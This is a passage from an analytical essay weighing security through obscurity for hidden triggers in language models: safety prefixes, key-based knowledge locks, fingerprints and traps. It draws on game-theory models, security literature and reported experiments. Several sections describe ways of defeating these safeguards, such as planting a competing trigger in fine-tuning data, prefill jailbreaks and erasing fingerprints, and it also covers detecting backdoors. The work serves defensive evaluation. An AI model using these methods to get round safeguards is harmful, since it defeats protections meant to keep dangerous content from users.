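The simplest version has two hackers and two systems that are identical except that one is closed. As an illustration, let each hacker be bad with probability 0.2, and let the two be equally skilled, so that each has an even chance of winning if they choose the same system. A win is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 3 to a good one, and k is 2. Suppose bad hackers choose the closed system and good ones the open system. A hacker who chooses the open system then meets the other there 80% of the time, and wins with probability 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A hacker who chooses the closed system meets the other only 20% of the time, and wins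 with probability 0.2 × ½ + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9.

| | Open system | Closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Good hacker's expected gain | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 |
| Bad hacker's expected gain | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |

This is an equilibrium because neither kind of hacker can do better by switching. A bad hacker finds the closed system's flaw first whenever at least one of the two hackers is bad, which happens 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). In the open system, a good hacker finds the flaw first 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²), and a bad hacker never does. Less competition makes the closed system attractive to both kinds of hacker, but only bad ones gain enough to cover the entry cost.

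If k rises to 6, even a bad hacker does better in the open system, getting 10 × ½ = 5 there instead of 10 − 6 = 4 in the closed one. Both hackers therefore go to the open system, and a bad one wins it 20% of the time. Nobody tries the closed one, so obscurity works in this case. Park and Park's first result excludes this case by requiring that a bad hacker's reward be at least twice k. Under that condition, a bad hacker is more likely to win in the closed system than in the open one, counting only the occasions when each system has a winner.

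Their main theorem allows many hackers and many systems. The number of hackers is random, and they differ in skill and motivation. Systems differ in value and, if closed, in what they cost to examine. If β is the fraction of hackers who are bad, then in every equilibrium in which anyone examines a closed system at all,

bad hackers' share of the value won in closed systems > β > their share in open systems.

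With enough hackers, a stronger result holds: any open system is more likely than any closed one to have a good winner, and less likely to have a bad one, even when the chance of no winner is included. This requires that a larger share of bad hackers than of good ones be among the most highly motivated, and that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. If everyone faces even a small cost to examine an open system, the proof no longer works, although Park and Park expect the result to hold in practice.

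"Enough hackers" can be a small number. Park and Park compare one open and one closed system, with a fifth of the hackers bad. They calculate that between 6 and 28 hackers are sufficient when the bad ones are, on average, twice as motivated as the good ones. The sufficient number rises as the two groups become more alike. It reaches 4,303 in their least favourable case, where the average motivations are 2 and 1.9, the closed system is expensive, and skill matters a lot.

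The model assumes that somebody always finds a flaw in any system that anyone examines, so secrecy can keep people from searching but can't make a search fail. People who defend obscurity usually believe that it does both. The theorem is good evidence that secrecy deters the wrong people, but weaker evidence about how much it protects against those who search anyway.

### When nobody can fix the flaw

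In the model, a win by a good hacker counts as a success because the owner then repairs the system. This is reasonable for a hidden trigger on a provider's own servers, since a provider that learns of a way around the trigger can choose a new prefix, retrain the affected models and replace them all, though checking that the repair worked may take some effort.

An open-weight model is more like the Mifare card. Its developer can publish a corrected version, but copies already downloaded keep the flaw, and an attacker will use one of those. Park and Park do not model this, but the two-hacker example gives an idea of the effect. Good hackers find the open system's flaw 96% of the time. If they publish it and nobody can repair the existing copies, attackers can use it 96% of the time, compared with 36% for the closed system, which makes the open system the less secure of the two. If they don't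 publish it, the flaw is still there for the next person to discover.

Openness keeps some of its value even then. Developers can avoid the mistake in their next model, and people who were about to rely on the trigger can decide not to. Hobbs and Dodd claimed roughly these benefits for buyers of locks. But the benefits go to future users, and they have to outweigh the harm from copies already released. For a trigger that guards dangerous knowledge in released weights, it isn't obvious that they would.

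The model's central effect may be stronger in one respect for triggers than for ordinary software. An attacker who keeps getting refusals will want to find the cause, but a good-faith researcher has little reason to look for a trigger that nobody has announced.

Park and Park discuss AI as a tool for finding flaws. It has made flaws so easy to find that people can't write and check repairs fast enough, and the backlog is growing. Good hackers may then feel less rewarded for reporting flaws, which Park and Park argue would widen the gap in motivation and strengthen their result. That is true of the result as they state it, which concerns who finds a flaw first. But if the repair comes months later or never, finding the flaw first is worth less to the defenders, in ordinary software as well as in AI models.

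### What AI developers can learn from security

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what decades of argument over secrecy in computer security can teach people now arguing about transparency in AI. They call the idea that hiding a system helps to protect it "in a technical sense *correct*", a concession that slogans against obscurity tend to leave out. If an owner builds in the best available protections and also keeps the design secret, attackers may have a harder time, because they have to learn how the system works before they can look for flaws in it.

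Advocates of open design object to the effects of secrecy over time. An owner who relies on secrecy as the main protection is taking a risk, perhaps without noticing, and experience suggests that closed development indirectly leads to weaker designs. Advocates recommend transparency as a way of reasoning about what to disclose to whom, and do not ask for every detail to be public. On this reading, open design is closer to using obscurity as an extra layer than the usual rhetoric implies. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether organisations that are allowed to keep secrets will still do the other work that security requires.

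Advocates of open design argue that AI developers should state what a system does not protect against as precisely as what it does. Security engineers do this in a threat model, which describes the attackers and conditions a design accounts for. Ideally, anyone who thinks of a new attack could tell immediately from the threat model whether the design covers it. The maker of an unlocking trigger, for instance, might have to state that it offers no protection once someone can retrain the model.

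Another lesson is the value of outside scrutiny. When NIST chooses new cryptographic standards, it requires public descriptions of all candidates and invites anyone to attack them. Hall and colleagues mention that an attack on SIDH, a key-exchange method, also broke a leading candidate built on it. The process worked as intended, since the flaw was found while the candidate was still under review. They add that terms of service often forbid researchers to probe AI models, a restriction that security researchers once faced and sometimes still do.

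The longest example, anonymised data, is closer to the problem of released weights. Companies and public bodies published supposedly anonymous records, including film-viewing histories from Netflix, and researchers showed they could identify people in them. These attacks encouraged a more careful mathematical theory of privacy and made organisations warier of publishing such data. But they did not help the people whose records were already public, because nobody could take those records back.

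Hall and colleagues also point out that disclosing how an AI system measures success can make the measure useless, because people start to game it. They know of no good parallel to this problem in security, which limits the analogy. Traps have a similar problem, since a trap is of little use once its pattern is public. Hall and colleagues also note that some people think biosecurity, where flaws are also hard to fix, is a better model for AI than computer security. Their paper mentions this comparison only briefly, even though it bears directly on whether openness helps.

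### Insecure until tested

Li and Kim apply the security community's scepticism to hidden triggers. They object to the name "positive backdoor", and they want people to presume that any protective claim resting on a hidden trigger is "not secure by default" until it has passed strict and standardised tests.

The tests would cover six properties. Effectiveness is whether the trigger reliably produces the intended behaviour, and harmlessness is whether the model otherwise works as well as before. Persistence is whether the trigger survives further training, and efficiency is how few resources it takes to install. Robustness covers both accidental activation and deliberate attempts to get round the trigger. Reliability is a looser category that covers risks from how people use the mechanism, such as a rival falsely claiming ownership. Li and Kim also want authors to state their threat model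 and to say whether each failure would leak restricted content, let an attacker override the policy, or degrade the service for legitimate users. They retested three published triggers on all six properties and found serious weaknesses in each.

Li and Kim expect some triggers to fail more than others. A fingerprint should be easy to install and last well, because the model only has to memorise a link between one input and one phrase. It may still go off by accident or leave room for a competing claim of ownership. SudoLM requires much more of a model, which must judge whether a question is about restricted knowledge and then check for the key. The boundary between restricted and public questions isn't written down, so the model has to infer it from examples, and Li and Kim expect boundaries like this to be brittle. If they are right, the triggers most useful for access control are also the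 least trustworthy.

Li and Kim answer three opposing views. One is that backdoors are inherently malicious and that defensive uses only make them respectable. They reply that a neutral name allows clearer threat models and enforceable standards. This doesn't quite address the worry that research on installing triggers also helps attackers, whatever the technique is called.

The next group would leave protection to cryptography and ordinary system controls. Li and Kim agree that these can give stronger guarantees, but argue that developers may still choose triggers because they require few resources and fit existing systems, and that claims made for them should then be testable. This is sensible, but it does not address whether a developer who could use an ordinary password check has any good reason to use a trigger instead.

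Their most convincing answer is to the third view, that good results on a benchmark are enough. A trigger can do well under one narrow set of conditions and fail when the inputs change, or when someone trains the model further or attacks it on purpose. A benchmark score describes average performance, so it can miss the one weakness an attacker needs. Farey made a related mistake about the Bramah lock when he trusted good workmanship to rule out an attack that nobody had yet seriously tried.

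Li and Kim's standard is compatible with open design but does not require all of it. The published proposals are already fairly open, since anyone can read how to build them and only the trigger's value needs to stay secret. But a provider that installs a trigger without telling anyone could run and pass all six tests privately, and outsiders would have no way to know. The people running the tests might also share the designers' blind spots. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted sceptical users to be able to check a mechanism for themselves, which requires the provider to disclose at least that the mechanism exists.

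## The case for obscurity as one layer among several

A provider can disclose that a trigger exists and still keep much else secret. Many security engineers do not object to that, as long as the secrets supplement protections that would work without them. In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, Gene Spafford, a computer scientist who helped spread the slogan "no security through obscurity" around 1990, traces it to Kerckhoffs's requirement for ciphers. Patel (2005) writes in *Security through obscurity* that specialists' real concern is security that consists solely of obscurity. This leaves open when a secret makes a fairly sound system safer and when it mostly hinders the defenders.

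### Why openness may make no difference

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, argued that under ideal conditions a secret does neither. He started from a result about ordinary software testing. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, perhaps one that shows up every ten minutes and then one that takes 42 minutes. As they fix bugs, failures become rarer, but only slowly. For a large program,

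failure rate ≈ K/t

where t is the time testers have spent on it so far and K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Let K be 1. After 10,000 hours of testing, the program fails about once in 10,000 hours. Security flaws are a kind of bug, and an attacker is in effect one more tester, so an attacker will need about 10,000 hours to find a way in.

Now suppose the owner hides the source code, which makes every bug five times harder to find. If the testers had full access before the owner hid the code, the attacker now needs 50,000 hours. But if the testers also had to work without the code, their 10,000 hours were worth only 2,000 hours of testing with it. They left five times as many failures behind, which cancels out the attacker's slower search, so the attacker needs 10,000 hours again.

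Anderson thought the choice between open and closed systems can still matter in practice. His later chapter *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* compares the equivalence result to a theorem in economics, which says that different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Real auctions of radio spectrum raised very different amounts, but the theorem is useful for identifying which conditions to check. Anderson's conditions for equivalence are that a system has many bugs, the bugs are independent, people find them at random, and the owner fixes them immediately.

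Some departures from these conditions favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully if they expect strangers to read their code, and vendors of closed products often keep quiet about flaws until bad publicity forces them to act. Other departures favour secrecy. Volunteers tend to neglect the boring parts of a system, while a hostile government can concentrate on those parts. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, testing it is also quicker on code that anyone can read. Several departures could go either way. For example, hostile testers are usually better than paid ones. When Sky encrypted the television channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally and put considerable effort into breaking the encryption.

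A hidden trigger is far from the ideal case. It is one mechanism with perhaps a handful of weaknesses, so the statistics of large programs hardly apply, and an attack that works will probably have variants that also work. The formula is still a useful rule of thumb. Secrecy deprives the owner of outside testers but slows attackers by a factor of λ, so it helps the owner only if insiders with full access do more than 1/λ of the testing that openness would have brought. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. Insiders would then have to do between a fifth and a third of that testing, which is a lot for a mechanism that few people in the company may know about. Park and Park conclude that secrecy favours attackers, largely because the hackers in their model choose which system to search.

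### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Peter Swire (2004) tries to explain why soldiers and open-source programmers hold opposite views of secrecy. He judges a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing the location of a base's booby traps helps attackers a lot and defenders very little, since the commander can brief the troops privately. Publishing a flaw in popular software may tell attackers little they could not find out themselves, and it reaches thousands of owners whom the maker cannot contact privately. Sometimes both effects are large, as when companies warn each other about new attacks, and sometimes the information is already so widely available that disclosing it helps neither side much.

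How well secrecy protects a system depends mainly on how closely each attack resembles a first attack. An earlier draft, Swire (2001), *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrates this with a pit covered in leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it is much less useful against someone who comes every night, survives the fall, or has read about it on the internet. If the owner fills in the old pits and digs new ones at random, even a regular visitor won't know where they are. How useful a hidden defence is therefore depends on how well it works the first time, how many attacks it faces, what attackers learn from each attack, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence.

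Among protective triggers in a model that attackers can only query, surprise matters more for traps than for safety triggers. A trap should catch a first attack that happens to contain its pattern, while a safety trigger is in the prompt whether or not the attacker knows about it.

Obscurity has a serious weakness against repeated attacks, because a determined person can send thousands of queries with little effort. Swire reports that US military computers were already facing over 10,000 attacks a month in 2001, and he doubts that a trap that works the first ten times will keep working against such persistence. A provider can limit queries or close accounts, but this only makes attempts somewhat harder.

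What attackers learn depends on the response. A visible refusal is like the pit, because the attacker sees at once that the attempt failed and can try another wording. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden surveillance camera, which burglars may never notice however often they come. A trap can work like the camera if the model answers or refuses as usual and the provider's staff receive a silent alert. If the provider then closes the account within seconds, the attacker may guess what happened, much as burglars would learn about the camera if they found their pictures online.

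Sharing also weakens the trigger, because anyone who finds a prompt that gets past it can post the prompt for others to copy. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed software flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further. But copying an attack does not always work. The security experts Swire interviewed described many attackers who follow a recipe and are stuck if step 23 fails.

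The provider's best advantage is being able to change the defence. If it installs a safety trigger during customers' training, for example, it could choose a different prefix for each customer. An attacker who discovered one prefix would have to start again on the next customer's model. Swire explains the strength of cryptographic keys in the same way. He also suggests shipping software in many slightly different versions, so that a virus that defeats one copy may fail on another. He compares this to sexual reproduction, which helps protect a species from parasites by mixing its genes.

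In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a reply on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) sharply criticizes Swire's model. Aitel argues that people who look for flaws normally run the program on their own machines, where they can restart it as often as they like, so no trap in it stays a surprise for long. Swire answered that some software runs only on somebody else's system, and Aitel agrees that web applications are an exception of this kind. A model behind a query interface is another exception, but an open-weight model is not. Swire also conceded to the security writer Adam Shostack that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. This is a problem for a provider, because the whole calculation depends on that estimate.

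### What the defender can learn

A hidden camera also gives the defender information about the attacker. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) argues that security theory has neglected this. Standard definitions let the attacker probe the system freely but don't let the system probe the attacker. Defence then looks hopeless, because the defender has to guard every way in and the attacker needs only one. But once the attacker is inside, the defender needs only one telltale sign to recognise the intruder, who has to hide all of them.

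Pavlovic illustrates this with a game between two players with equal forces and borders of equal length. The defender must keep enough land to store something valuable. Players can see the opponent's next move anywhere on a straight line between two points they hold. A defender who stays in a compact circle sees nothing beyond it, so the attacker can surround the circle, see where the defence is thinnest, and push there. If the defender instead lets the attacker push a dent in the border, the defender can see into the dent and learn what is coming. By giving up a little more land for more information, the defender can eventually contain the attacker.

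Pavlovic calls this a toy model, and it favours the defender, since the attacker takes every bait and the defender starts with land to spare. It also doesn't explain how a defender would collect such information in practice. For a model provider, the equivalent of giving up land might be answering some suspicious but fairly harmless requests to learn what the user is after, though this would be unwise if the answers were themselves dangerous.

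By the same argument, obscurity alone can work when the designer knows who the opponents are and what they don't understand. A childproof lock has no key, and protects toddlers only because they can't work out the mechanism. Film companies similarly relied on DVD buyers' ignorance when they put the decryption key on every disc. Most buyers had no idea where to look, but programmers worked out the system and distributed software that decrypted the discs for everyone else. Provider-run models face both careless users and experts, and a trigger that stops the careless users may do nothing about the experts.

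### Decoys and the people who attack them

Network defenders have used deception for decades. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense (2021)* distinguishes three common forms. A honeypot is an elaborate fake system that keeps an intruder busy. Decoys are simpler fakes, placed in large numbers among the real machines. Honeytokens are fake items, such as login details, that no legitimate user has a reason to use. All three resemble the traps an owner might train into a model, and researchers have tried such trapdoors in image classifiers.

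In 2013, Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed using decoys to protect stolen password files. The system stores several plausible passwords for each user, and a separate computer records which one is real. A thief who steals the file and cracks all the passwords still has to guess which one to use. With 19 decoys for each real password, a random guess sets off an alarm 95% of the time. Juels and Rivest published the whole design, but it still works on a thief who has read it, because the thief doesn't know which passwords are decoys. This holds as long as the decoys look real and the thief has not also broken into the second computer.

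The best experimental evidence on this difference comes from a US government project described by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues in *The Tularosa Study*. They recruited more than 130 professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to test their networks by attacking them. Each worked alone on a copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys that answered scans much as real machines would but rejected every break-in attempt. They also warned some participants, both with and without decoys, that the network might contain deception.

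*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the first day's results for 123 people. The last column of the table shows the number of detected attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows that would have worked on several of the machines.

| Group | People | Successful attacks reported per person | EternalBlue attempts detected per person |
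|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys clearly hindered the attackers. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. In those groups, 52% of the commands that included a target's address gave a decoy's address. The paper gives a combined average of 1.4 successful attacks for the two groups with decoys, which cannot be right if the separate averages are 2.3 and 1.9.

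The warning did not help attackers avoid the decoys. Warned participants used the main attack tool on more decoys than unwarned participants did, an average of 3.42 compared with 1.7, and touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants were looking for the deception. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, later writing that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

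The researchers suggest that the warning made the decoys more effective, but this is less certain. Eleven people in the warned group tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the unwarned group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as less progress by the warned group, but it could also mean that the warning helped that group avoid wasting time. They tested many measures and left out most of the comparisons that showed no significant difference. The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, although one person who faced no decoys complained that the network "was filled with deception".

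The participants had one day, faced no real consequences, and were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. In Swire's terms, these are nearly ideal conditions for a hidden defence, because every attack is a first attack and nobody shares what they learn. People attacking a chatbot can try again the next day and share what they found. Half of the machines in the decoy groups were fake, far more than the share of prompts a model owner could turn into traps without annoying honest users. Some of the effect came from confusion and frustration, which may not slow an automated attack. Still, the results suggest that an owner could announce that a model contains traps without making them useless, as long as the patterns stay secret.

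### How much a second layer adds

Defence in depth means arranging several protections so that an attacker must defeat more than one. Suppose that 1,000 attacks meet two layers, each of which stops 90%. The first layer lets 100 through. If the second layer's failures are independent of the first's, it stops 90 of those, and 10 attacks succeed, or 1%. But if the attacks that defeat the first layer are exactly those that defeat the second, all 100 succeed, and the second layer has added nothing. In general,

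share that gets through = (share that passes layer 1) × (share of those that also passes layer 2)

so the second layer's failure rate against all attacks is the wrong figure to use. It has to be measured on the attacks that have already beaten the first.

A hidden trigger may not fail independently of a model's ordinary refusals. Both are learned in training and stored in the same weights, and further training could weaken both. The French trigger in the *Gaperon* models shared components with ordinary French, so complete independence is hard to assume for other triggers. A filter that runs as a separate program should fail more independently, although a disguised request might still get past both the filter and the model.

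Even independent layers will eventually fail if the attacker has enough attempts. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds as

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

where p is the chance that a layer fails, n is the number of layers and N is the number of independent attempts. With p at 10% and 100 attempts, two layers have a 63% chance of letting at least one attack through. A third layer reduces this to about 10%, and a fourth to 1%. This is the attraction of adding layers, because each new one makes up for roughly ten times as many attempts.

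The advantage shrinks if an attacker who has beaten a layer once can beat it every time, a case Lohn also considers. The expected number of failed attempts is then n(1 − p)/p, which is 18 for two layers and 27 for three. An attacker who can't learn would need about 100 and 1,000 attempts. Each extra layer now adds only nine failed attempts, and its main value is that every attempt gives the defender another chance to notice. If the defender detects each failed attempt with a probability of 20%, the chance of making 18 of them unnoticed is 0.8¹⁸, or about 2%. Some attackers will be lucky and need fewer attempts, so the average chance of success against two layers is around 13%. Without detection, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed.

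Lohn assumes that a defender who catches an attacker repairs every broken layer, and that attackers do not share what they have learned. Neither assumption is safe for a chatbot, but Lohn's calculation still supports Swire's preference for the camera over the pit. Against attackers who can keep trying, a hidden layer that raises a silent alarm is probably worth more than one that visibly blocks a few more requests.

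### The danger of relying on the extra layer

The usual objection is that people rely on a hidden layer instead of treating it as an extra. They see that few attacks succeed, conclude that the system is sound, and put off fixing the underlying flaws. In Anderson's example, banks protected cash card PINs for some 20 years with security processors that hardly anyone outside the payment industry had examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had prevented both early attacks and the outside scrutiny that might have shown the banks how weak the processors were.

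People who accept obscurity as a layer can argue that the owner should also test the system without it. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on their Llama 2 model, which answered 26.18% of harmful questions without the trigger prefix and 3.64% with it. Suppose the provider also had a separate filter that independently stopped 90% of harmful answers. About 0.4% would get through with the trigger working and 2.6% without it. If the provider would be willing to run the service at 2.6%, the trigger is a useful extra. Otherwise, the provider is relying on the trigger, which must then meet the standards of a main protection.

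This test is a good guard against complacency, but it only removes the trigger. An attacker who knows the trigger might be able to do more than avoid it, so the provider should also test against someone who knows the trigger and the whole design. Somebody has to insist on these tests, because a provider with a low attack success rate and a secret that still seems safe has little immediate reason to run tests that might show a higher rate.

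## Whether a trigger can do the work of a secret key

Defenders of open design and people who accept obscurity as a layer would both let a provider rely on a secret that works like a key. Their first disagreement with proponents of hidden triggers is over whether a trigger's value is such a secret. Experiments can partly settle this. It is fairest to start with attackers who lack the model's weights, because most triggers in provider-run models target them.

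### Which secrets a defence may keep

Researchers who study adversarial examples met this problem earlier. An adversarial example is an input, often an image with changes too small for people to notice, that makes a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. Other researchers soon broke most of the published defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, largely blame poor testing. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and to test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed using that knowledge. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. By that standard, the low attack success rates that Wang and colleagues reported for their safety trigger against an unsuspecting customer are only a starting point.

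Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a small secret on two conditions. The owner must be able to generate a new secret efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must learn nothing about the secret from the answers. A defence that draws fresh random numbers for every input meets both conditions, even if everyone knows how it draws them. A defence that adds the same secret list of numbers to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows what an output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the secret.

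A key must also be hard to guess, and the attacker must need it to defeat the mechanism. Several triggers fail the second requirement.

### How much guessing a trigger requires

Cryptographers measure resistance to guessing in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible secrets, so a secret of b bits takes up to 2ᵇ guesses. The safety prefix has 150 tokens, and if each is a random choice from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000,

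bits = 150 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 150 × 14.97 ≈ 2,245.

Standard encryption keys have 128 or 256 bits, and the ten-token SudoKey has about 150. Wang and colleagues chose the length of the safety prefix for its effect on refusals and the computation it adds, not for resistance to guessing.

The calculation assumes that only the exact string works, as with a password. A trained model may accept other strings as well. If each of an attacker's guesses succeeds with probability q, then

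expected number of guesses = 1/q, and effective bits = log₂(1/q).

The length of the trigger no longer appears in the formula. Some tolerance for inexact triggers is harmless. The *Gaperon* models accepted their three Latin words in nearly any order, and if a model ignored the order of all 150 tokens in the safety prefix, about 1,370 of the 2,245 bits would still remain. Learning a category instead of a string, such as "gibberish in this position" or "a word that means bright", is much worse, because q can then be close to 1 however long the trigger is. The lock that Su and colleagues tested with the wake word "Vivid" opened for three synonyms practically every time, so it had almost no effective bits against anyone who thought of a synonym.

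Li and Kim measured this for fingerprints. They trained Llama 2 7B on eight secret strings, each placed in a template with a request to decrypt a message and a hint that the message is a fingerprint. They also trained it on eight wrong secrets with a different answer, to teach it to distinguish them from the real ones. They then tried prompts increasingly similar to the real ones. The last column below shows the formula applied to their results.

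| Prompt | Tests | Fingerprint appeared | Effective bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,000 | 0.7% | 7.2 |
| Only the words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 1.4% | 6.2 |
| Unrelated text in the original template or a similar one | 112 for each template | 50.9% and 47.3% | about 1 |
| A wrong secret of the same kind, in the original template or a similar one | 8 for each template | 100% and 100% | 0 |

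The paper's descriptions and sample prompts are inconsistent about which result in each pair belongs to the original template, but the rates are so close that it hardly matters. Eight tests are few, but wrong secrets worked in all sixteen, so they evidently work most of the time.

Xu and colleagues, who designed the fingerprint, had mostly found it much more selective, so the training details may matter a good deal. When Li and Kim trained the model on the same data eight times instead of three, the share of empty prompts that produced the fingerprint rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%, but the phrase appeared 59 times instead of 17 because the model repeated it more.

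Li and Kim also looked at nine attention heads in the model's last three layers. The heads focused on the first token of the template that follows the secret, whether the secret was right or wrong. This suggests that the model responds mainly to the template, which Xu and colleagues published, and only weakly to the secret. Li and Kim consider the finding tentative.

An owner can tolerate some of this, because a suspect model that gives the odd answer to a wrong secret still shows a sign of copying. An unrelated model would not be expected to give that answer. The greater danger is that the copier finds the fingerprint first. An empty prompt produces it about once in 140 tries, so finding it takes very little effort. Li and Kim tested two ways of erasing a fingerprint whose triggers and response are known, and both reduced the response rate from 100% to zero.

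### Getting past a trigger without knowing it

A customer of a fine-tuning service never sees the safety prefix and has practically no chance of guessing it. Li and Kim confirmed that the method works against the attack it was designed for. They measured an attack success rate of about 5.5% on Llama 2, and on the newer Llama 3.1 8B the method reduced the rate from 94.7% to 6.9%.

They then simulated a customer who suspected a hidden trigger but did not know its value. This customer's upload included a few examples that taught the model to comply after a random string the customer chose. The competing trigger raised the attack success rate from 5.5% to 18.76% (the paper's appendix gives 18.86%), and to 26.79% when the customer used it throughout the upload. This attack does not depend on the provider's prefix, so a longer or more random prefix would probably not have helped.

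The effect of the same competing trigger varied with routine training settings, with attack success rates from 12.83% to 33.21% across five combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. A provider could look for settings that favour its own trigger, but customers sometimes control some of them. OpenAI's service, for example, let Wang and colleagues choose the number of passes and scale the learning rate. Still, 33% is far below the 95% that the attack achieves with no defence, so the provider's trigger gives some protection even against this customer.

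The safety prefix did not protect the model against a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Li and Kim used a type in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. With the prefix in place, the model complied with 94.55% of harmful questions, about as many as with no defence. Wang and colleagues never claimed to stop jailbreaks, and a provider can block this one by not letting users write the start of the reply. But the result suggests that the trigger only restores the refusals the model had before, along with their weaknesses.

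The important figure for an unlocking trigger is how often the model answers a guarded question without the key. Li and Kim rebuilt SudoLM because its designers had not published any code, so the rebuilt version may differ from the original. They used the same ten-token key and the same two tasks, one locking medical knowledge and the other locking facts about particular invented authors.

| Guarded questions answered without the key | Asked directly | With a jailbreak |
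|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 0.27% | 45.73% |
| Facts about particular authors | 66.94% | 85.56% |

The medical lock stopped nearly everyone who simply asked, but it failed almost half the time against the jailbreak. The 150 bits in the key didn't help because the attacker never tried to guess the key.

The lock on authors leaked without any attack. The leak rate is uncertain, since the accuracy, precision and recall that Li and Kim report for the same lock imply about 42% instead of 66.94%. At either rate, the lock would be useless for protecting private facts. The model also refused about a third of the requests it should have answered. Its answers about the guarded authors were correct only 42.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a model trained on the same facts without a lock.

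Adding training data didn't solve the problem. When Li and Kim tripled the number of unrestricted examples for the medical lock, wrongful refusals fell from 9.2% to 6.4%, but precision also fell, from 99.9% to 97.9%, meaning the lock let more restricted answers through.

### Replacing the secret, and what it costs the model

A provider can replace a safety prefix fairly easily, since it trains the model afresh for each customer anyway. Li and Kim trained their protected model further on two public sets of general instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, adding the provider's safety examples again each time. The attack success rate rose only to 8.0% with Alpaca and 7.27% with Dolly.

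Replacing a SudoKey means retraining the lock on thousands of examples. A leak is serious in the meantime because Liu and colleagues designed the key to open all of the model's restricted knowledge at once. The lock also weakens when the owner updates the model for unrelated reasons. The medical lock's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 71.52% after further training on Alpaca, and to 85.99% after Dolly. These averages understate how much the lock had weakened. Together with the precision and recall in the same table, they imply that the model answered about 85% of medical questions asked without the key after Alpaca and 35% after Dolly, compared with 0.3% before. An owner who didn't retest the lock after an update might not notice that it had almost stopped working.

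Fingerprints lasted far better. All eight survived training on Alpaca, Dolly and a set of school mathematics problems. They also survived when Li and Kim deleted 30% of the weights in the model's attention components and 40% of those in its other main layers, then trained it on Alpaca. The fingerprints nearly vanished only when they deleted half the weights in both, and the training that followed removed the rest.

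This durability helps an owner recognise copies later, but Li and Kim point out that a fingerprint is effectively single-use, because showing it in court or in public reveals the trigger. The eight secrets share a template and a response, so revealing one gives a copier most of what they would need to find the others.

Training a trigger into a model sometimes makes the model worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic, whereas choosing a longer password doesn't affect a system's other abilities. Li and Kim gave the models standard tests before and after installing each mechanism, with no trigger in the prompt. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

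| Mechanism | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Easy science questions (ARC-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 41.83 → 42.51 | 13.87 → 17.21 | 76.35 → 77.44 |
| Safety trigger | 45.31 → 43.36 | 24.03 → 18.35 | 74.41 → 73.74 |
| Medical lock | 41.83 → 36.46 | 13.49 → 17.23 | 76.30 → 75.21 |
| Lock on particular authors | 41.83 → 38.10 | 13.49 → 6.14 | 76.30 → 64.14 |

The fingerprint did no visible damage, while the lock on authors did the most, cutting the mathematics score by more than half. Some of the damage from the safety trigger may come from the harmful examples in the same training run, as Wang and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models are small and old, and their mathematics scores were already poor, so the size of these changes may not carry over to current models.

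### When the attacker learns the secret

If keeping a value secret protects a system, revealing the value should weaken that protection a lot, while revealing the design should weaken it only a little. Two defences from related areas of research allow this comparison.

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector called BEAT for backdoors that somebody else has planted. Suppose a company builds its product on a rented language model, and the model's publisher has secretly trained it to drop its refusals when a certain phrase appears. BEAT keeps a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. It puts each user's message after the probe, samples the openings of ten replies, and measures how far they differ from the replies to the probe alone. If the message is ordinary, the model still refuses. If it contains the publisher's phrase, the model starts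 to comply with the probe, and BEAT flags the message. BEAT depends on its probe much as other defences depend on a hidden trigger, although nobody has trained the model to respond to the probe in a special way.

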